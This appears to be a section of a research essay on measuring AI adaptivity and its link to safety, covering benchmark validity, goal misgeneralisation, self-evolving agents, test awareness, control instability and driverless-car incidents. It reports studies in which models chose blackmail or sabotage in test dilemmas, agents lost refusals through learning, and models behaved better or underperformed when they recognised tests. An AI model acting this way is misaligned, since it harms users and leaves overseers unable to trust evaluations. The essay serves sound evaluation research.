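### What 56 benchmarks measured

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

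The capability benchmarks failed the discriminant test. For example, rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as they did with each other. Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent test. Rankings on different benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, were often only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations needn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may cover several different things.

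Some safety benchmarks appeared to measure capability. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported test of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to decide who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

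Desai and colleagues note a similar result from 2024, when Ren and colleagues found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress in safety. Companies could likewise present a stronger model's higher score as progress in adaptivity when it reflects only general skill.

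In a regression predicting how closely two benchmarks' rankings agreed, sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). Two tests that change the rules of a grid game might therefore agree because they both use grids. A better second test would have a different format, such as office work with real tools.

None of this tells us directly about adaptivity tests. The study covered 11 concepts:

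- four capabilities: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization
- seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour

Adaptivity is not among them, and the study included only tasks with a single prompt and reply, which rules out any test where the rules change partway through. Other results are only suggestive. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3, although both are supposed to test how a system handles unfamiliar rules.

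However, Desai and colleagues also checked OR-Bench, and it passed. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, meaning how often a model turns down harmless requests. Its rankings correlated far more strongly with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks. The same comparison would work for adaptivity, and would require a few dozen models, at least two adaptivity tests in different formats, and some ordinary competence tests.

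### Changing the evidence on purpose

Correlations require many systems, but a method that Kim and Kim proposed in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (November 2026) works with one. The tester changes a task or the evidence about it and checks whether the system's reasoning changes to match.

They distinguish two kinds of change to the task. The first alters the surface but keeps the rule, so the system should behave as before. The second alters the rule while keeping as much of the surface as possible, so the system's behaviour should change. Using both is important because a system that ignores every change would pass the first kind, and one that reacts to every change might pass the second.

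To test how a system responds to changes in the evidence, the tester copies it several times at the same point in a task and gives each copy different information. Suppose the refund agent has concluded that customers have 30 days to return an item.

| New information | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Its refund on day 20 was wrong | reconsider the time limit |
| Its refund on day 20 was right | keep the rule |
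| The order numbers have a new format | keep the rule |
| Nothing new | keep the rule |

In the first case, the agent should revise the time limit and not, say, its rule about damaged goods. Repeating the test shows whether the agent does this reliably or by chance.

The controls can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent P revises its rule in 90% of cases when the evidence contradicts it and in 85% when the evidence is irrelevant, while agent Q does so in 70% and 5% of cases. P looks more responsive if we count only the contradictions, but it revises its rule almost as often when the evidence is irrelevant. Kim and Kim recommend reporting the two figures separately because a single score would hide this.

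They note that an earlier test, Belief-R, already checks whether language models revise a conclusion when new facts warrant it and keep it when they don't. They propose a broader method but don't compare models to show how well it separates adaptivity from competence. They acknowledge that a change meant to alter only the surface of a task can make it harder or give away a clue. A tester also can't always see what rule an agent is following, and asking the agent may produce an explanation that has little to do with its decisions.

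### Predicting scores from the demands of a task

A competence score depends on which tasks are in the test. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in half of 100 trials. If the tester adds 1,000 trials with the reward right in front of the agent, and the agent passes them all, its score rises to 95%, though it is no better at finding its way. An adaptivity score would also rise if a tester added many changes that hardly matter.

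Microsoft's *ADeLe* avoids this by rating the tasks as well as the models. It scores how much each task demands of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and domain knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. A model's level for an ability is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success. Comparing a model's profile of ability levels with the demands of a new task gives a forecast of whether the model will succeed. Microsoft built profiles for 15 models and reports that the forecasts were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, making them more accurate than traditional methods.

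This can help separate the difficulty of the new rules from the difficulty of switching to them. Suppose such a forecast predicts that the refund agent will score 80% under the old policy and 75% under the new one. Then only 5 of the 40 points it lost at the change are due to the new policy being harder. Its final level of 72% is close to the best we could expect from it, so it has adapted almost fully even though it never got back to 80%.

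ADeLe uses a profile of a system's ordinary abilities to forecast its performance on unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has shown that these forecasts work for tasks whose rules change partway through. But if the profile could also predict how well a system recovers from a hidden change, a separate adaptivity score would add little, so anyone proposing one should show that it improves on the forecast.

### A short list of checks

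1. Choose the measure before the test, and publish each system's level before and after the change.
2. Compare systems with similar starting levels, or compare each one with the score its starting level predicts.
3. Start some copies under the new rules to see what they already know.
4. Freeze the configuration before the change, and record any human help.
5. Give every system the same budget for attempts, text and tools, including the baseline agent.
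6. Report the immediate loss and the rate of relearning separately.
7. Include changes and evidence that the system should ignore.
8. Check that the score agrees with an adaptivity test in another format, and that competence doesn't explain the agreement.

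## How adaptivity can reduce harm and how it can add to it

Even an accurate measure of adaptivity can be a poor measure of safety. Adaptivity may still make systems safer. Developers test a system under the conditions they can foresee and fix the failures they find, so many of the remaining accidents happen under conditions nobody tested. A system that notices such conditions and recovers should have fewer accidents.

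*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for adaptivity in human-shaped robots, which may work for years. Most developers train a robot's software once and then freeze it, but its parts wear, its sensors drift, and its users want new things from it. A walking routine tuned for new joints might cause a fall once the joints loosen, but a robot that could relearn how its body moves might stay upright.

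The argument that adaptivity reduces harm holds only if the system adapts in the right way. In experiments, systems have adapted towards the wrong goal and lost the effects of their safety training as they learned. A system that overcorrects can also become unstable.

### When skill carries over but the goal doesn't

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave an agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end of the level.

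This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same points in training, so training didn't favour one goal over the other.

A success rate can hide the problem. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small lead may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it mostly collected coins that happened to lie in its path. Without the baseline, 59% would look like partial success. A tester who scored how often the agent reached the end of the level would have found nothing wrong.

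More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins placed anywhere in the level. However, developers have to know what to vary, and in this case that means already having noticed that the goal was ambiguous.

More adaptivity can also help. *CoinRun* describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in the changed levels, without being told its reward there, and reports that it pursued the coin correctly. This supports the case for adaptive systems, but the game's two candidate goals are obvious and easy to tell apart. The refund agent might have learned to approve honest claims, claims with a photo attached, or politely written claims, and its training records might fit all three.

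### Whether trained good behaviour carries over

Developers train language models to behave well in some situations and then release them into others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether the good behavior carries over, using fictional dilemmas that Anthropic had built to test its Claude models. Each dilemma gives the model, acting as an agent, a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

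The Claude 4 models sometimes took the unethical option. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. This resembles CoinRun, because "behave well" and "behave well in a chat" looked the same during training.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and averaged its misbehaviour over the three dilemmas. The sizes below are in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

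| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the model declining the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that good behaviour can carry over. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, yet the model then behaved better when it had to act itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

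Training on near-copies of the test carried over much less well to other situations. It lowered misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the results of broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

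It is also hard to predict from the training examples what a model will learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

By December 2026 the assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with smaller and older models and a fixed set of scenarios, and they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.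 Some training affects behaviour in situations very different from those it covered, but developers can't yet rely on this.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A tester who reads a model's written reasoning to find out its goal may therefore learn less than before.

### How learning after release wears away safety training

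A model can also lose good behaviour it started with. Self-evolving agents improve themselves after release by retraining their own model, storing lessons in memory, writing new tools or rearranging the steps of their work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-improvement "misevolution" when it has harmful results.

In two of their experiments, agents improved at ordinary programming and then received requests for harmful code. The table shows how often they refused and how often the requests succeeded.

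| What the agent changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful successes before | Harmful successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: lessons from three rounds of software tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory agent's refusals fell by 45 points, but harmful successes rose by only 20, so refusal rates alone would overstate the damage. The workflow agent's new procedure was seemingly harmless: it wrote three solutions and chose one. However, it tended to select the more detailed solution, and more detail can make a harmful program more harmful.

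Agents that retrain their own models show a similar decline. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families through 500 steps of self-training. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% at the end, so the share they failed to refuse grew at least sixfold. The paper predicts a further collapse with longer training, but its curves had levelled off by step 500.

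Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent similar to the refund agent. It dealt with customers for 100 rounds and kept a memory of what had earned good ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure how much worse the agent got, but the logs make the cause fairly clear. The agent had adapted successfully to its feedback, and a test that scored it by customer ratings could have recorded an improvement.

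In related tests, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. One medical agent, given a history in which calming replies were well received, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Such cases show that a misleading history can cause this behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how often a real history would mislead an agent, because the researchers chose the examples to do so.

### Harmless experience can be enough

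Comparing agents before and after learning leaves some doubt about what caused a decline. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, criticises the earlier work for showing an overall decline without tracing individual failures to specific things the agent learned. Some failures might result from chance or from giving the model more text to read.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out the second explanation. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, and only by storing notes, so the models' weights never changed. For comparison, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often five models carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

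| Model | Before learning | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer prompts made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the decline in safety. The notes describe how to get things done, and harmless tasks never give an agent a reason to write down when it should stop. Giving the agent more notes at a time made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. In a simulated household, the researchers repeated the safety test every 20 steps, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

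Not all of this is a loss of safety training. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, came mainly from the notes helping the agent format its output properly. In those cases, the agent had apparently been safe only because it got the commands wrong. A tester can easily mistake such errors for caution before the agent learns to correct them.

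The remedies tried so far have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the memory agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues let agents also remember harmful requests they had refused. This reduced harmful behaviour, but the agents also refused more harmless requests.

### How fast correction becomes unstable

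Adaptation can also do harm even when the goal is right and the system retains everything it has learned. If feedback arrives late, a system that makes large corrections may keep correcting an error it has already fixed.

Suppose a plane's nose points 10 degrees off course, and each second the controller corrects a fixed share of the error it measures. A cautious controller corrects half the error and an aggressive one corrects 120% of it. The table shows each controller's error in degrees when measurements arrive one second late. It also shows the aggressive controller's error when measurements arrive immediately.

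| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error, one second late | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| 120% of the error, one second late | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |
| 120% of the error, no delay | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The aggressive controller is the better of the two when there is no delay, but with a one-second delay it swings the nose further and further to each side.

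An adaptive controller faces the same limit on how fast it can learn. Suppose the plane has a constant fault that needs a constant correction, θ*, and the controller learns it gradually from the error it sees:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \gamma\,\big(\theta^* - \theta(t-\tau)\big)$$

Here θ is the correction learned so far, γ is the adaptation rate and τ is the delay. The learned correction settles down only if γτ is less than π/2, so the longest delay the controller can tolerate is:

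$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{2\gamma}$$

The controller can tolerate a delay of up to 0.79 seconds at an adaptation rate of 2 per second, but only 0.16 seconds at 10 per second. Faster adaptation generally leaves less room for delay, though the exact limit differs in practice because real controllers learn several quantities at once and the aircraft's own motion also affects it.

This makes recovery time an incomplete score. When feedback arrives quickly, the faster-adapting of two systems will look better, but it may also be closer to instability. The refund agent's feedback could easily arrive late, since a customer may take a week to complain. A tester can check for instability by repeating the rule-change test with longer and longer delays until the agent starts to overcorrect, for instance by swinging between refusing nearly everything and approving nearly everything.

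### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. The effect of its control surfaces on its motion varied greatly with speed and angle, so a fixed controller couldn't suit every part of a flight. One of the three planes, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the MH-96 adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. The system lowered the gain when it detected too much oscillation at the frequencies where instability was likely, and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as possible without the plane becoming unstable, which gave quick responses but deliberately kept the plane close to instability. Pilot ratings support the case for adaptivity. Pilots generally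 rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two planes or higher, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backup systems. A planned wing-rocking maneuver went too far, and the plane's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, the plane was pointing 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued during the descent until the nose was at right angles to the flight path, and the plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet.

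Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, but the plane was upside down in a dive. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The plane broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the plane and its controller, modeling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the control surfaces that steer pitch and roll. The simulated plane drifted, paused at about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real plane, it didn't rock its wings excessively, and it never came out of its spin, probably because the model lacked the pilot's recovery techniques.

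According to Dydek and colleagues, the fault changed the plane so much that it no longer behaved as the controller's designers had assumed, and none of the gains the MH-96 chose were adequate. The accident is therefore weak evidence about the danger of adapting too fast, but better evidence that an adaptive system with a good record can fail when a change goes beyond those its designers had in mind.

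Their proposed remedy was also an adaptive controller. It adjusts more settings than the MH-96 and accounts for the limits of the control surfaces. When a surface can't move any further, part of the remaining error comes from that limit, and the controller doesn't learn from that part. Otherwise it might keep learning to push harder on a surface already at its limit, much as an autopilot does in Woods's account of decompensation. In the simulation, this controller recovered from the same fault.

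Dydek and colleagues showed recovery from only one simulated fault, so their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller is too strong. They also knew about the fault when they designed the controller, so by Chollet's standard the engineers did at least some of the adapting.

### Scoring safe conduct during adaptation

Supporters of adaptivity tests can reply that these hazards are reasons to keep measuring adaptivity and to include how a system behaves while it adapts. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for robots that keep learning: how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what it costs while adapting, and how often safety gets worse. They also want every update to pass a safety check before it takes effect. They found no standard benchmark for this, and no existing system that explicitly prevents an update from weakening a safety-critical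 skill.

Freezing a system doesn't automatically make it safer. Suppose a shop's refund policy changes, and the shop compares a frozen agent with one that learns, using 1,000 requests, 20 of which are fraudulent.

| | Frozen agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on 980 honest requests | 294 | 98 |
| Frauds paid | 1 | 6 |
| Total cost, if a fraud costs $300 | $3,240 | $2,780 |
| Total cost, if a fraud costs $500 | $3,440 | $3,980 |

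A wrong decision on an honest request costs $10 here. The learning agent is cheaper overall if a fraud costs less than $392, and the frozen agent is cheaper above that. An adaptivity score based on accuracy would favour the learning agent whatever a fraud costs, so the shop needs separate counts of the two kinds of mistake to choose between the agents.

Some of the measurements are easy to add. A tester can repeat a set of harmful and harmless requests at regular intervals while the agent learns, and report the two results separately so that an agent can't look safe by refusing everything. The set has to be large, because if an agent has begun to do something harmful in 1% of cases, ten requests have about a 10% chance of showing it, and a tester needs about 300 for a 95% chance. The tester also has to check often, because the customer service agent went wrong within a single ten-round interval.

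The test also has to include limits the agent should respect, because a score for getting past obstacles goes up whether the agent works around a fault or bypasses a prohibition.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to score. A tester can detect it only in a situation where the intended goal and the mistaken one lead to different actions, and to design that situation, the tester has to think of the mistaken goal first. Testing the agent under many different changes makes it more likely that such a situation will arise by chance, but nobody can list all the goals that fit an agent's training.

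A published safe-conduct score would also give developers something to train on. Training on near-copies of the test, as Kutasov and colleagues did, can improve the score while hardly improving behaviour elsewhere. Testers would therefore have to keep these requests as secret as the rule changes and replace them once developers have seen them.

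## Comparing adaptivity scores with safety in deployment

An adaptivity score is useful for safety only if systems that score well go on to cause less harm. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test's scores forecast an outcome that matters outside the test. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing AI systems' adaptivity scores with their safety records after release.

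Researchers have rarely checked other AI tests in this way either. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases in which good test results didn't translate into usefulness. One is Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation but missed 67% of cases in use. Because all 28 cases involve such a gap, they can't show how often good test results do translate into usefulness.

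### The gap between tests and real use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an "evaluation gap" and gives three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in real use, and no test before release can anticipate every way a system might fail. The report cites a study of language models trained to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

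The third reason is the main argument for testing adaptivity, but safety tests seldom measure it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 agent benchmarks into ten categories of risk. Robustness was the only category with no benchmark devoted mainly to it.

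Researchers can't easily substitute an existing safety benchmark for real outcomes. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how well the four rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.10, below the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. An adaptivity score could therefore appear to predict safety well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

To apply a test result to real use, a tester has to assume that the test resembles real use in the ways that matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this a "linking assumption". It compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts covered a narrow range, separate from the real queries. For an adaptivity test, the assumption is that the changes in the test resemble those the system will meet in deployment, in frequency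 as much as in kind.

Suppose one refund agent mishandles 20% of the requests affected by policy changes, and another mishandles 10%. Each agent's adaptivity score is the same however many requests the changes affect. But the second agent makes one fewer mistake per 10,000 requests if changes affect one request in 1,000, and 100 fewer if they affect one in ten.

Yu and colleagues propose a similar correction for refusal tests, which multiplies a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were over 100 times as common. The formula therefore gives about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries, and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure equivalent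 to 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.)

### When a system recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. In this invented example, neither model mistakes real work for a test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
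| Share of test tasks it recognises as tests | 90% | 20% |
| Harmful actions when it recognises a test | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful actions when it doesn't | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions a tester would see | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions in real use | 2% | 0.5% |

The tester would choose model A, which is four times as harmful in real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence when a model may know it is being tested. Bad behaviour is still informative, since a model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

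Adaptivity tests may be especially exposed to this problem. A hidden rule change can look like a test, because a real shop would usually email its staff about a new refund policy. A system that is good at noticing changed conditions might also notice when it has moved from a test to real work. If so, the test behaviour of the systems with the highest adaptivity scores would be the least reliable guide to their behaviour in deployment, though this is only a conjecture.

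A model can also underperform on purpose, which Bengio and colleagues say has happened in experiments. That would make its adaptivity score too low. A tester can reduce both problems by replaying records of real work, including real policy changes, so that the test contains fewer clues that it is a test.

### Waymo's safety record

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of AI safety in real use, because US regulators require their operators to report crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

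The human injury rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

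Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and leaves out freeways. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven were on one day in May in the San Francisco Bay Area, when cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software so that its cars were better at recognising construction zones and slowed down when they might be in one. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

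The update didn't solve the problem. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

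These failures were rare. Waymo says its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (quoted in SFist, 2026). At that rate, they did so at least 380,000 times in the 38 days from the first Phoenix entry to the Bay Area ones, or about 29,000 times for each entry reported in the filing. The failure rate on freeways was probably much higher, because Waymo's daily figure seems to include city streets.

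### How Cruise's safety manoeuvre caused harm

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many faults, and a test of graceful degradation might reward it. A tester who only checked whether the car cleared the lane after a crash would have counted this as a successful recovery. Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

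Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes a further problem in April 2026. An empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and still drove into it. The table compares the four kinds of failure.

| Case | What the car noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | it did not recognise the closure signs | drove into the construction zone |
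| Waymo, Bay Area lanes | it missed the zone or gave other hazards priority | drove between the cones |
| Waymo, flooded road | it detected the water | slowed down but kept going |
| Cruise, pedestrian | it detected a collision but misjudged the type | pulled over with a person underneath |

### What the driverless cars can tell us

The cases show that a system can have an excellent average record and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation. They also show that detecting a problem and responding well to it are separate abilities in real use, as they were in SAIL-ON's games. A single recovery score would not have distinguished the flooded road, where the car detected the danger, from the Phoenix ramps, where it didn't.

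We can't tell from these cases whether adaptivity scores predict safety, because nobody has published adaptivity scores for these cars to compare with their safety records. They also aren't clear examples of novelty. Every developer of driverless cars knows about construction zones, so Waymo's entries into them may show a gap in ordinary competence. Waymo's low injury rate may come partly from adaptivity, but it could equally come from good sensors, careful driving and years of preparation for known hazards.

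People also did much of the adapting. Waymo's engineers wrote the June update, and its remote staff can step in when a car has trouble. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that the company's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions that are no longer on the road.

Another difficulty is that the seven entries in one day are statistically closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Human drivers make mistakes largely independently of one another, but cars that share software share its weaknesses, so a single unusual road layout can cause errors in many of them.

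### Heart-rate recovery and later deaths

Medicine has a recovery score that researchers have checked against real outcomes. After exercise, heart rate tends to fall more slowly in people whose nervous system regulates the heart poorly. In *Heart-Rate Recovery Immediately after Exercise as a Predictor of Mortality* (1999), Cole, Blackstone and colleagues measured how much heart rate fell in the first minute after a treadmill test in 2,428 adults. They called a fall of 12 beats per minute or less abnormal, and followed the patients for six years.

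| Recovery in the first minute | Patients | Died within six years |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (12 beats or less) | 639 | about 19% |
| Normal (more than 12 beats) | 1,789 | about 5% |

The patients with abnormal recovery had four times the risk of death. They might have been older or less fit, so the researchers adjusted for age, sex, other signs of heart disease, and how much work each patient had managed on the treadmill. This halved the relative risk, from 4.0 to 2.0 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7). Those factors explained part of the association, but recovery still predicted deaths that the rest of the examination didn't.

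The heart-rate result is convincing because it held after adjusting for the amount of work a patient managed on a treadmill, which is a competence score. An adaptivity score would have to pass the same kind of test, by predicting safety in deployment after adjusting for competence.

Even this score is a limited guide to individual patients. About four in five of those with abnormal recovery were still alive after six years, and over 40% of the deaths were among patients with normal recovery. The cutoff also depends on how the doctor runs the test. These patients walked slowly during the first minute after exercise. A later study at the same clinic had patients lie down immediately and used a cutoff of 18 beats. Likewise, the same recovery time may mean something different in AI tests with different tools or feedback.

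AI developers may also train their systems to raise a published score, whereas patients have little reason to train for a one-minute drop in heart rate. A link between adaptivity scores and safety that held in the first study could then disappear, so researchers would need to repeat the study with newer systems.

### Slow recovery before a collapse

Ecologists use recovery to predict when a system will collapse. Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator of a Nearby Catastrophic Shift*, showed in several ecological models that recovery from small disturbances slows down as a system approaches a tipping point. A simple equation shows why:

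$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - x^2$$

Here *x* is the state of the system and *a* describes how favourable its conditions are. When *a* is positive, the system settles at $\sqrt{a}$, but it collapses if something pushes it below $-\sqrt{a}$. When *a* falls to zero, the resting point disappears and the system collapses without a push.

| Conditions (*a*) | Resting point | Drop that causes collapse | Recovery time after a small disturbance |
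|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |

Recovery time here is how long the system takes to regain about 63% of a small loss. In this model, it equals one divided by the drop that would cause a collapse, so a tester can use small, harmless disturbances to estimate how large a shock the system could survive.

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, confirmed the effect in the laboratory. They grew cyanobacteria, which shade one another from harmful light, and gradually turned up the light. From time to time they diluted the culture to remove some cells. The population took longer to recover as the light approached the level that caused the population to collapse.

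The method works only if the pressure builds slowly compared with the system's recovery and someone measures the same system repeatedly. A sudden large shock can cause a collapse without recovery slowing down first. Recovery can also slow down before changes that aren't collapses, as Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) showed in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, so some warnings will be false alarms.

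An overloaded AI agent can meet these conditions. Suppose the refund agent can process 100 claims an hour, and the payment system fails for ten minutes. The backlog takes 10 minutes to clear if 50 claims arrive each hour, 40 minutes if 80 arrive, and more than three hours if 95 arrive. The agent may decide every claim correctly throughout, so the problem would not show up in its accuracy, but the longer recovery times show that it is nearing its capacity.

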